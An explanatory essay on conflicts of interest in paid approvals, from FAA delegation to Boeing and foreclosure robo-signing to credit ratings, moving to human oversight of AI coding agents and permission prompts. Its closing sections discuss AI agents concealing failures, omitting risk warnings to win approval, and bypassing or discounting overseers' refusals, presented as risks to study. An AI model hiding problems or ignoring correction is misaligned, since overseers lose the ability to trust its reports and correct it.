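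In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, unions for FAA staff warned that it went against human nature to expect a company to rule against its own financial interest. The FAA was planning a reorganisation that the unions said would cut its engineers' role in overseeing certification by 60 per cent. The unions therefore had jobs to protect, but their warning described fairly well what was happening at Boeing.

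Defenders of delegation point out that American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, over roughly 90 million flights. This is strong evidence that certification as a whole was not failing badly, but weaker evidence for the system that began in 2005, because airliners stay in service for decades and most of the planes on those flights had designs the FAA had approved before then. The figure also leaves out both MAX crashes, since neither involved an American airline. Regulators grounded two aircraft Boeing developed under the new system, the 787 (because of battery fires) and the MAX, although the House committee accepts that delegation did not cause all of their problems.

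### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It lets authorised representatives contact the FAA directly and forbids their employers from stopping them. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers can be fined for interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses as representatives. Before it delegates findings on a critical system, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how fast a pilot will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

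These changes make it less risky for an engineer to object and easier for the FAA to hear about it, but they don't change who pays the engineer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

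Congress could have removed the manufacturer's leverage over the engineers by having someone else choose and pay them, as in experiments with auditors assigned at random. That would be difficult when so much of the relevant expertise is inside one company.

The FAA has since done more of the important design review itself. When it approved a smaller version of the MAX, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely behaviour. The process took almost a decade, partly because of the closer review and partly because Boeing had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

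### The approvals Boeing lost and regained

The FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the last check on each finished plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its general authority to act for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years in May 2025.

Final checks by government inspectors did not prevent the next serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had removed it for a repair and put it back without the bolts that secured it. The FAA had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate. Its inspectors had no financial reason to overlook missing bolts, but by the end of production the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month, and by summer 2026 it had raised the limit to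 47, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

From 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that findings over eight months had been comparable in both sets of weeks, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July. It said its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production. That is a good reason for the change, since an inspector on the factory floor can see whether a panel's bolts are installed.

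Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors is a much better test than asking whether Boeing's staff are honest. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have recorded fewer problems in their weeks. But the announcement doesn't include the numbers. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that the company would regain the task if they did well, so they may be less strict now that the comparison has ended. Even similar findings could mean that both groups missed the same faults.

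The FAA's supervision therefore still matters. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes an inspector general's audit of 737 and 787 production that found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to find and resolve problems. The FAA could check whether Boeing's staff stay strict by having its own inspectors re-examine a random sample of the planes those staff approve, without telling the staff in advance which ones.

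## What has finance learned from paying for signatures?

Boeing pays the engineers who approve its designs. In finance, too, the party that wants an approval often pays for it. Financial approvals are easier to check afterwards, because borrowers repay or default and investments make or lose money. The table lists four kinds of financial approval that researchers, courts or regulators have examined.

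| Approval | Who pays | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement in a foreclosure case | The company collecting the loan, which employs the signer | Having to prove the debt at a trial |
| Fairness opinion on a merger | The company whose directors ask for it | Shareholders suing the directors for carelessness |
| Credit rating | Usually the company that issues the bond | Blame for buying a bond that later defaults |
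| Investment consultant's recommendation | The pension fund or other investor | Blame for choosing a fund manager who does badly |

### Foreclosure papers nobody had read

In roughly half of American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house. If the homeowner contests the case, the lender can ask the judge to decide without a trial. It supports the request with an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the homeowner owes. The person who swears to it is supposed to know the facts personally.

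In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine for free, questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who signed these statements for the mortgage company GMAC. According to the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He compared the main figures in each affidavit with the company's computer system and checked the borrower's name. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the attached documents. His staff then took the signed pages to a notary without him, although the notary was supposed to witness the oath.

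Stephan estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 96 affidavits would fill an eight-hour day. Many of the 400 papers were other documents, such as deeds, but if he had divided his day equally among them, he would have had 72 seconds for each.

His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, so we can't blame a fee per signature. He believed he was following GMAC's procedures, and he relied on the outside lawyers who drafted the affidavits to get the facts right, while the court relied on his oath. GMAC needed signed affidavits and, like Cigna with its batch refusals, organised the work so that the signer could do little more than sign.

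Chase worked the way GMAC did. A Chase manager testified in the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* that the company's managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. She did not know the facts herself but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. The practice became known as robo-signing. GMAC halted foreclosures in 23 states after Stephan's testimony came out, according to the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer*.

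In February 2012 the five largest companies that collected mortgage payments, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $20 billion was to go to borrowers as reduced loan balances, cheaper refinancing and similar help. The rest was cash for governments and for people who had lost their homes. The settlement also covered other abuses, such as mishandling borrowers' requests for easier terms, so only part of the total can be attributed to careless signatures.

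The companies also agreed that signers would review the records before swearing to them, and an independent monitor checked whether the companies complied. They also agreed not to pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. That ban would have changed nothing for Stephan, who already had a fixed salary and needed fewer documents and more time.

Most of what the robo-signers swore to was probably true. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because bankruptcy law protected the borrower. Stephan's quick look at the balances would probably have missed such a case, since the homeowner did owe the money.

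### What directors get from a fairness opinion

In September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, which leased railway cars, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had spoken for 20 minutes. The directors had not read the agreement or seen a study of the company's value. The shares had been trading below $40, so the price looked generous. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million.

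The court said the law did not require an outside valuation. But Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they have chosen with reasonable care, so boards now had a strong reason to buy a valuation. Investment banks sell this protection as a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which made these letters less necessary, but boards kept buying them.

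The bank that writes the fairness opinion on a merger has often helped arrange the deal, and much of its pay may depend on the deal going through. A bank paid $1 million for the opinion and $9 million when the merger closes would probably lose the $9 million if it called the price unfair. American rules have required banks to disclose such arrangements to shareholders since 2007, but still allow them.

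A bank rarely has to lie to reach the convenient answer, because valuation depends heavily on judgement. A standard formula values a company at C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, g is its expected growth rate and r is the return investors demand. If C is $100 million and g is 3 per cent, the company is worth about $1.67 billion when r is 9 per cent and $1.25 billion when r is 11 per cent. Both values of r may be defensible, so the bank could call any price between the two results fair.

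*Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) examines mergers from 1994 to 2003. Eighty per cent of the companies being bought had a fairness opinion, as did 37 per cent of the buyers. The sellers' opinions made no measurable difference to the outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, which suggests that the opinion helped them bargain. But their share prices did about 2.3 percentage points worse when the deal was announced than those of buyers without one. One explanation is that directors sought opinions to protect themselves when they already expected shareholders to dislike a deal, in which case the opinions did not make the deals worse.

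Cain and Denis (2013) compared the valuations inside these letters with later evidence of what the companies were worth. Banks working for buyers valued the target far too highly on average, while banks working for sellers showed little or no bias. Contingent fees did not appear to make the valuations worse. When the sellers' opinions became public, share prices moved in the direction the valuations implied, so investors learned something from the letters, even though directors have reason to buy them whether or not they are informative. Investors learn less from the bank's conclusion that the price is fair than from the figures behind it, because a bank that thinks a price is unfair will seldom say so in a letter.

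### When the issuer pays for the rating

Investors used to pay for bond ratings by subscribing to the rating agencies' publications. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In the years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests whether the payment system mattered by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose to match. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality,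 where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

A higher rating can be just as accurate as a lower one. An issuer that hires an agency may show it plans and accounts that subscribers would never see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that the agencies predicted defaults relatively more accurately and sooner after issuers began to pay. The more optimistic ratings also went to companies that later earned higher profits. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 and better informed afterwards. That would explain why ratings rose, but not so easily why they rose only for the bonds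 where S&P had the strongest reason to please the issuer.

Rating agencies respond to the charge of bias by arguing that they depend on their reputation. A rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, and a large agency has thousands of clients, so it would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. Covitz and Harrison (2004) tested this argument on about 2,000 rating changes in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If agencies delayed bad news to protect valuable clients, bond prices should already have fallen a long way by the time of the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation mattered more than the conflict of interest.

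Before the financial crisis, rating agencies rated huge numbers of securities built from home loans. A small group of banks produced these securities and paid well for the ratings, so losing one of those banks as a client hurt an agency far more than losing one ordinary company. The securities were also new, so investors had little history to judge the ratings against. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of these securities. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017.

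A rating agency can become more lenient after its reputation is damaged. When a procedural mistake shut S&P out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial property loans, it eased its standards relative to its rivals and won back some of the business. Competition can also weaken ratings. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older two gave companies higher, less informative ratings. Issuers can choose which agency to hire, and competition gives them more chances to find a favourable one.

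Threatening the agencies with lawsuits distorted ratings in a different way. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed them to more liability and regulation. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that the agencies then gave companies lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative. An agency can be sued for rating a failing company too highly, but if it rates a sound company too low, it usually faces only that company's complaints. The agencies seem to have shifted towards rating too low, as overseers do when they are blamed for only one kind of mistake.

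Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove the conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited the paying client's existing investments. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to examine the rating. A bank that wants its AI agents checked could face the same problem whether it or the vendor pays the reviewer.

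### Advice that moves money

The people who run pension funds often have little training in picking investments, so they pay consultants to recommend fund managers. *Picking Winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2016) examines recommendations of funds that pick American shares, made by consultants who together advised most of the American market between 1999 and 2011.

A consultant's recommendation brought a fund substantially more money from investors. But the recommended funds did no better than the others, and in simple averages they returned about one percentage point a year less, partly because consultants favoured large funds. Past returns explained only a small part of the consultants' choices. Softer qualities, such as how well a manager presented the fund and served its clients, mattered more.

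Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that clients may keep paying for this advice because it reassures them. If a manager loses money, a pension fund's trustees can show that they followed a professional's advice, and a trustee who ignored the advice would find the same loss harder to defend. This protection from liability works best if most trustees hire the same few firms. However, the study measured returns and flows of money, not trustees' motives. Trustees may believe that the advice works, since a single fund would need decades of results to find out that it doesn't.

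A consultant's fee is usually smaller than the cost of following the advice. Suppose a pension fund with $1 billion pays $200,000 a year (0.02 per cent) for advice, and follows it by hiring managers who charge 0.5 per cent when a fund that tracks the whole market would charge 0.05 per cent. The managers cost an extra $4.5 million a year, more than 20 times the consultant's fee. A principal who considers only the price of a signature can overlook the cost of the decision it approves.

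The evidence also covers only part of a consultant's job. Consultants help clients decide how much to hold in shares and bonds, negotiate fees and rule out managers with poor controls. Good help with these tasks may justify the consultant's fee even if the fund picks are worthless.

### Loan officers who overrule the model

A loan officer can sometimes override a bank's credit model, either by lending to someone the model would reject or by refusing someone it would accept. As with bail, the bank can later find out whether the officer was right only when the decision was lenient.

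Even the loans that banks do make are easy to judge by the wrong standard. Suppose a loan earns the bank $600 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,400 if the borrower defaults. The bank breaks even when

600 × (1 − p) = 5,400 × p,

where p is the chance of default, so it makes money on any group of borrowers who default less than 10 per cent of the time. If ordinary loans default 3 per cent of the time and officers' overrides default 8 per cent of the time, the overrides look bad, but they still add to the bank's profit.

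The evidence on whether people improve on credit models is mixed. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied an American car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to its human underwriters. The algorithm's loans made 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. Its advantage was larger for complicated loans and for those where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. The study didn't test whether underwriters could improve the algorithm's decisions by overriding them, but it suggests that their incentives partly explain why they did worse.

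Taking away the right to override doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined more than 240,000 loan applications at a European bank where a model made the decision. Loan officers, who were paid more for lending more, entered the information. When an application failed, they often changed the details and ran it again until it passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default than their final scores implied. The officers had lost formal authority over the decision but kept some real authority because they controlled the model's inputs.

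Discretion helped in other cases. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised trial on a platform for companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Lenders who were given a slider to adjust the AI's recommendation made better credit decisions, on average, than those without it. Companies that sell on credit often have information about a customer that the model lacks, such as why a payment was late.

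Iyer, Khwaja, Luttmer and Shue studied Prosper, an American website where ordinary people lend to strangers. They found that the interest rates these lenders settled on predicted defaults 45 per cent more accurately than the borrowers' exact credit scores, which the lenders could not see. The lenders had less training than the bank's officers, but they were risking their own money, while somebody else bore the losses on the officers' loans. The lenders could also see details such as what the borrower wrote about the loan.

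A model can also make people work harder. In a trial at a Colombian bank, Paravisini and Schoar randomly varied whether loan committees received a credit score. Committees did more of the work themselves and passed fewer cases up to managers, even when they had only been told to expect a score after giving their own view. They may have wanted to avoid looking careless once the score arrived. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, put in less effort when they had a good AI. Timing may explain the difference, since the recruiters saw the recommendation first and could rely on it, whereas a committee that expects a score later has a reason to prepare.

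### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks use models for much more than lending, and an error in one can be very expensive. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for "effective challenge" of models in guidance known as SR 11-7. This means that informed and objective people should examine each model critically and be able to get it changed.

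SR 11-7 named three conditions for this: incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers had better incentives if they were separate from the model's developers and if their pay and the bank's culture supported criticism. They needed enough technical knowledge to find faults, and enough authority and backing from senior managers to get them fixed. These conditions are close to three that Sterz and colleagues later set out for human oversight. SR 11-7 also went further than the EU's AI Act by treating pay as part of the problem. Stephan at GMAC would have failed on competence and influence even with the best incentives, because he lacked the time, the documents and any say in the process.

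The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge, but the conditions are now expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It mentions incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest between groups such as developers and reviewers.

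Independence covers only part of what "incentives" used to cover. A reviewer can report to a different manager from the developers and still lose part of a bonus if a profitable model starts late. Even a reviewer who loses nothing by objecting may have no incentive to look hard. The new guidance sensibly gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the bank's organisation chart, but rigour is hard to see from outside, and pay is one of the few things a supervisor could check.

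The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had advised banks to track overrides.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks are to rely on their existing risk management for these systems. The OCC said in its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three supervisors planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including AI agents.

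On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", its term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what could go wrong and how much power the bank has given a system, rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

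For riskier uses, the framework suggests more direct human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that this can mean a person who approves each action beforehand, or one who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. The number of actions also matters, since an AI agent could send an overseer as many requests in a day as Stephan had documents. But the framework sets no requirements for banks, so a bank that lets an AI agent move money has wide freedom to decide how much time its overseers get and whether their pay depends on approving quickly or on being right.

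## How do these incentives affect the oversight of AI agents?

Most people who oversee AI agents do it while trying to get something else done, unlike bank examiners and FAA inspectors, who review other people's work for a living. Many are software developers. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that AI agents take through the public programming interface of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes, runs and tests programs on the user's computer, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, Anthropic reports in a study of about 235,000 users.

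Each question Claude Code asks takes up developers' time, and they aren't paid extra for answering, so they have a reason to want fewer questions. A company that employs staff to approve its AI agents' actions gives those staff the opposite incentive, because their jobs depend on being asked.

### How an AI agent asks for approval

The most common form of consultation is the permission prompt, in which the AI agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. When Claude Code's "auto mode" came out in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to deleting them. Users could write "allow rules" for commands they didn't want to be asked about again, or switch the prompts off.

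Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, a separate AI program, the classifier, checks each action in the user's place, looking for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Under auto mode's escalation rule, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that gives final approval to a separate reviewing AI agent.

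In code review, an AI agent bundles its changes into a "pull request", which a developer approves or rejects before the changes become part of the shared program. Outside programming, a company might let an AI agent buy anything under $100 by itself but require it to ask about larger purchases.

AI agents also ask questions that no rule requires. Anthropic classified the reasons Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. In 35 per cent of those stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation.

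### When is asking worth the trouble?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Waiting is valuable because the human knows how good the action is and the robot can only guess, an assumption that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit. If asking has no downside, and she always allows actions that are good for her and stops those that would do harm, the robot never does worse by asking, and it does better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

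Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the AI agent acts alone, the average result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A perfect overseer allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which raises the average to 0.7 × 10 = 7. An overseer who approves everything leaves the average at 1, minus any value lost by asking.

Most overseers fall somewhere in between. Let each question cost 0.5, and suppose the overseer wrongly vetoes 10 per cent of the good actions and stops a share s of the bad ones. The average result is then

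0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − s) × 20 − 0.5 = 6s − 0.2.

This exceeds 1 only if s exceeds 0.2, so asking is worthwhile only if the overseer stops more than 20 per cent of the bad actions.

| Overseer | Good actions vetoed | Bad actions stopped | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Glances | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Reviews carefully | 10% | 80% | 4.6 |
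| Refuses often, for fear of blame | 50% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |

With these numbers, the principal does far better with an overseer who refuses half of the good actions out of fear than with one who only glances at the actions. This result depends on bad actions being common and seriously harmful.

Most commands that a coding AI agent wants to run are harmless, so the size of the possible damage matters more than the overseer's skill. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad and loses 20, even a perfect overseer saves only 0.02 per question, less than the 0.5 lost by asking. If a bad action loses 100,000, an overseer who catches just 5 per cent of bad actions saves 5 per question. A principal should therefore have the AI agent ask about the few actions that could do enormous damage, even if the overseer is mediocre, and let it take the rest without asking.

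Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she allows the good action in the example 73 per cent of the time and the bad one only 12 per cent of the time. An overseer on a flat fee may not follow this pattern, since the fee is the same for a trivial action as for a disastrous one.

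The human in the game is also the principal, because she bears the results, so the robot can learn what is good for her from her approval. When the overseer is someone else, who has to get through a list of requests by five o'clock, an approval may reflect only the overseer's wish to finish work.

### Who writes the rule for asking?

Suppose a company has an AI agent that makes 1,000 purchases a week, and a team that reviews any purchase above a limit. With the limit at $500, the team reviews 100 purchases a week. If the team persuades the company to lower the limit to $50, the team reviews 600. The extra 500 purchases average $150, and 1 per cent of them are mistakes that waste the whole amount. Catching every one of those mistakes would save $750 a week, but the extra reviews, at $20 each, would cost $10,000.

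The team may sincerely believe in the lower limit. Its members see every mistake they catch, while the delays affect other departments. But the team's size depends on the number of reviews, so the company should have someone else set the limit, or at least ask the team how many of its reviews changed anything.

No one seems to have measured whether review teams pad escalation rules for AI agents in this way. The published figures come mostly from coding, where users often write the rules themselves and the bias is toward less review. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

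This is unsurprising, since the prompts cost these users time and earn them nothing, but it may still be bad for their employers.

In some workplaces the overseer has no say in how the agent is set up. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One had to ask another team to set up the AI agent and didn't think their own team had chosen the model. Administrators can also control Claude Code's settings for a whole company, and Garner Health used this to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

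The maker of the AI agent has interests too. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, and an AI agent that rarely stops is a more attractive product. The company also argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily improving safety. It has good evidence for this, but it also profits from the conclusion. A maker can also benefit from an approval prompt. If a user clicks "approve" and something goes wrong, the maker can point to the click, much as Tesla could have pointed to the driver's turn signal.

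### Approving to clear the queue

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that approval fatigue is a risk, and the company later ran an experiment to find out how much people miss.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did nothing. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers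 refused 6 that auto mode let through.

In the example above, an overseer who stops 13.6 per cent of bad actions isn't worth asking if they also veto 10 per cent of good ones. If they veto only 3 per cent of good ones, they need to stop about 12 per cent of bad ones to break even, so they are just worth asking. The experiment didn't measure how often the testers refused safe commands. It also doesn't show how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked, so we can't work out from these figures alone how much better auto mode is.

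The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, although people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue doesn't explain why the reviewers missed 83 per cent of the dangerous commands near the beginning. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have had no reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them or anyone they worked for. Anthropic doesn't say whether their pay depended on what they caught. If it didn't, they were in much the same position as an overseer who earns a flat fee for signing. A second group paid a bonus for each dangerous command caught would have shown how much the incentive mattered.

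Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes before starting work. They may review plans more carefully because they have more to lose. A user who accepts a bad plan gets the wrong program and has to start again, whereas a risky command usually does no harm. However, plans are also rarer and easier to read, and people can dislike a plan for reasons of taste. The difference is therefore consistent with an effect of incentives but doesn't prove it.

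New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring it but have changed how they do it. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

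The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched their AI agents at work. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the result. To save time on the review, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the AI agent's plan and assumed it had followed it.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
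- They trusted the AI agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Most of this is evidence of limited time and knowledge. One developer complained that every correction meant reviewing all the code again, because the AI agent might have changed something else too. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, and better incentives wouldn't have taught them the language.

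Two other developers gave accounts that were closer to describing incentives. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The other was happy to let the AI agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. The amount of checking seemed to depend on who would suffer from a mistake and who would have to answer for it. This impression comes from only two interviews, and the researchers and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft.

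Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an AI agent if they benefit when its output is approved. A developer who uses a coding agent nearly always benefits, because approval lets the work continue. This conflict of interest is worse when the employer also measures how much code the developer finishes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

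None of these studies compares overseers who are paid for each consultation with overseers who aren't, or varies who takes the blame for a bad approval. Direct evidence about people who oversee AI agents for pay is scarce. The argument that benefiting from being consulted distorts their work rests mainly on theory and on evidence from medicine, finance and aviation.

### Learning what gets signed

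Developers often use human feedback to train AI models, and they judge AI agents partly by how often users reject the results. An approval can therefore affect an agent's future behaviour as well as its next action. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could go wrong when a tired overseer approves anything that sounds fluent and confident. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simple plans that leave out the difficulties. These are easier to approve without thinking, so overseers check even less, and the next round of training has worse data.

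Suppose an AI agent finishes a task, but one of its changes might corrupt a database. If the agent mentions the risk, the overseer has to investigate and approves the work 70 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if the agent doesn't mention it. Training that rewards approval will push the agent towards leaving the warning out, even though nobody wanted to teach it to hide problems. Prendergast's worker likewise does best by telling the boss what the boss wants to hear.

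An overseer who gets a bonus for clearing requests quickly will prefer summaries that raise no doubts, as a tired overseer would. If an overseer whose job depends on being consulted gives high ratings to an AI agent that checks with them often, training may make the agent ask more questions than the principal needs.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. They cite research showing that AI agents can conceal failures, for example by inventing a file they couldn't find. This research makes the loop more plausible, but it doesn't show that careless approvals caused the concealment.

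Developers could reduce the risk by checking a sample of approvals against an independent judgement of the work before using the approvals for training. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an AI agent's style changes as its overseer tires. If the agent's summaries get shorter and more confident late in the day, it may be adapting to the overseer's fatigue.

### Should an AI agent discount a self-interested overseer?

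Building AI agents to take an overseer's motives into account could make them impossible to correct. An agent that has watched someone approve 400 requests in an hour could reasonably conclude that the next approval will mean little, and stop asking. It could then dismiss a refusal on the same grounds.

In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what an action is worth has reason to let the human decide only if she never makes a mistake. Otherwise, it expects to do better by bypassing her. When asking itself lowers the payoff, a robot that is very confident but not certain may also bypass her. Suppose the AI agent in the earlier example believes that the action is good with probability 0.99, when the true figure is 0.7. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9.7 and that asking a perfect overseer is worth 9.4, so it doesn't ask. In fact,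 acting alone is worth 1 and asking is worth 6.5.

An AI agent can't easily tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, since both stop something it had judged to be good. If its goals are wrong, good overseers will often refuse its proposals, and it could take these refusals as evidence that the overseers are biased. The AI agents that most need correction would then seem to have the most reason to ignore it.

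This is a strong objection to letting AI agents decide which overseers to obey, but not to consulting overseers less, because an AI agent can ask less often and still always stop when told to. The off-switch game leaves out this possibility, since the robot must either wait for the human's verdict or bypass her. In practice, a Claude Code user can turn off every permission prompt and still interrupt the AI agent at any time, and experienced users tend to do more of both.

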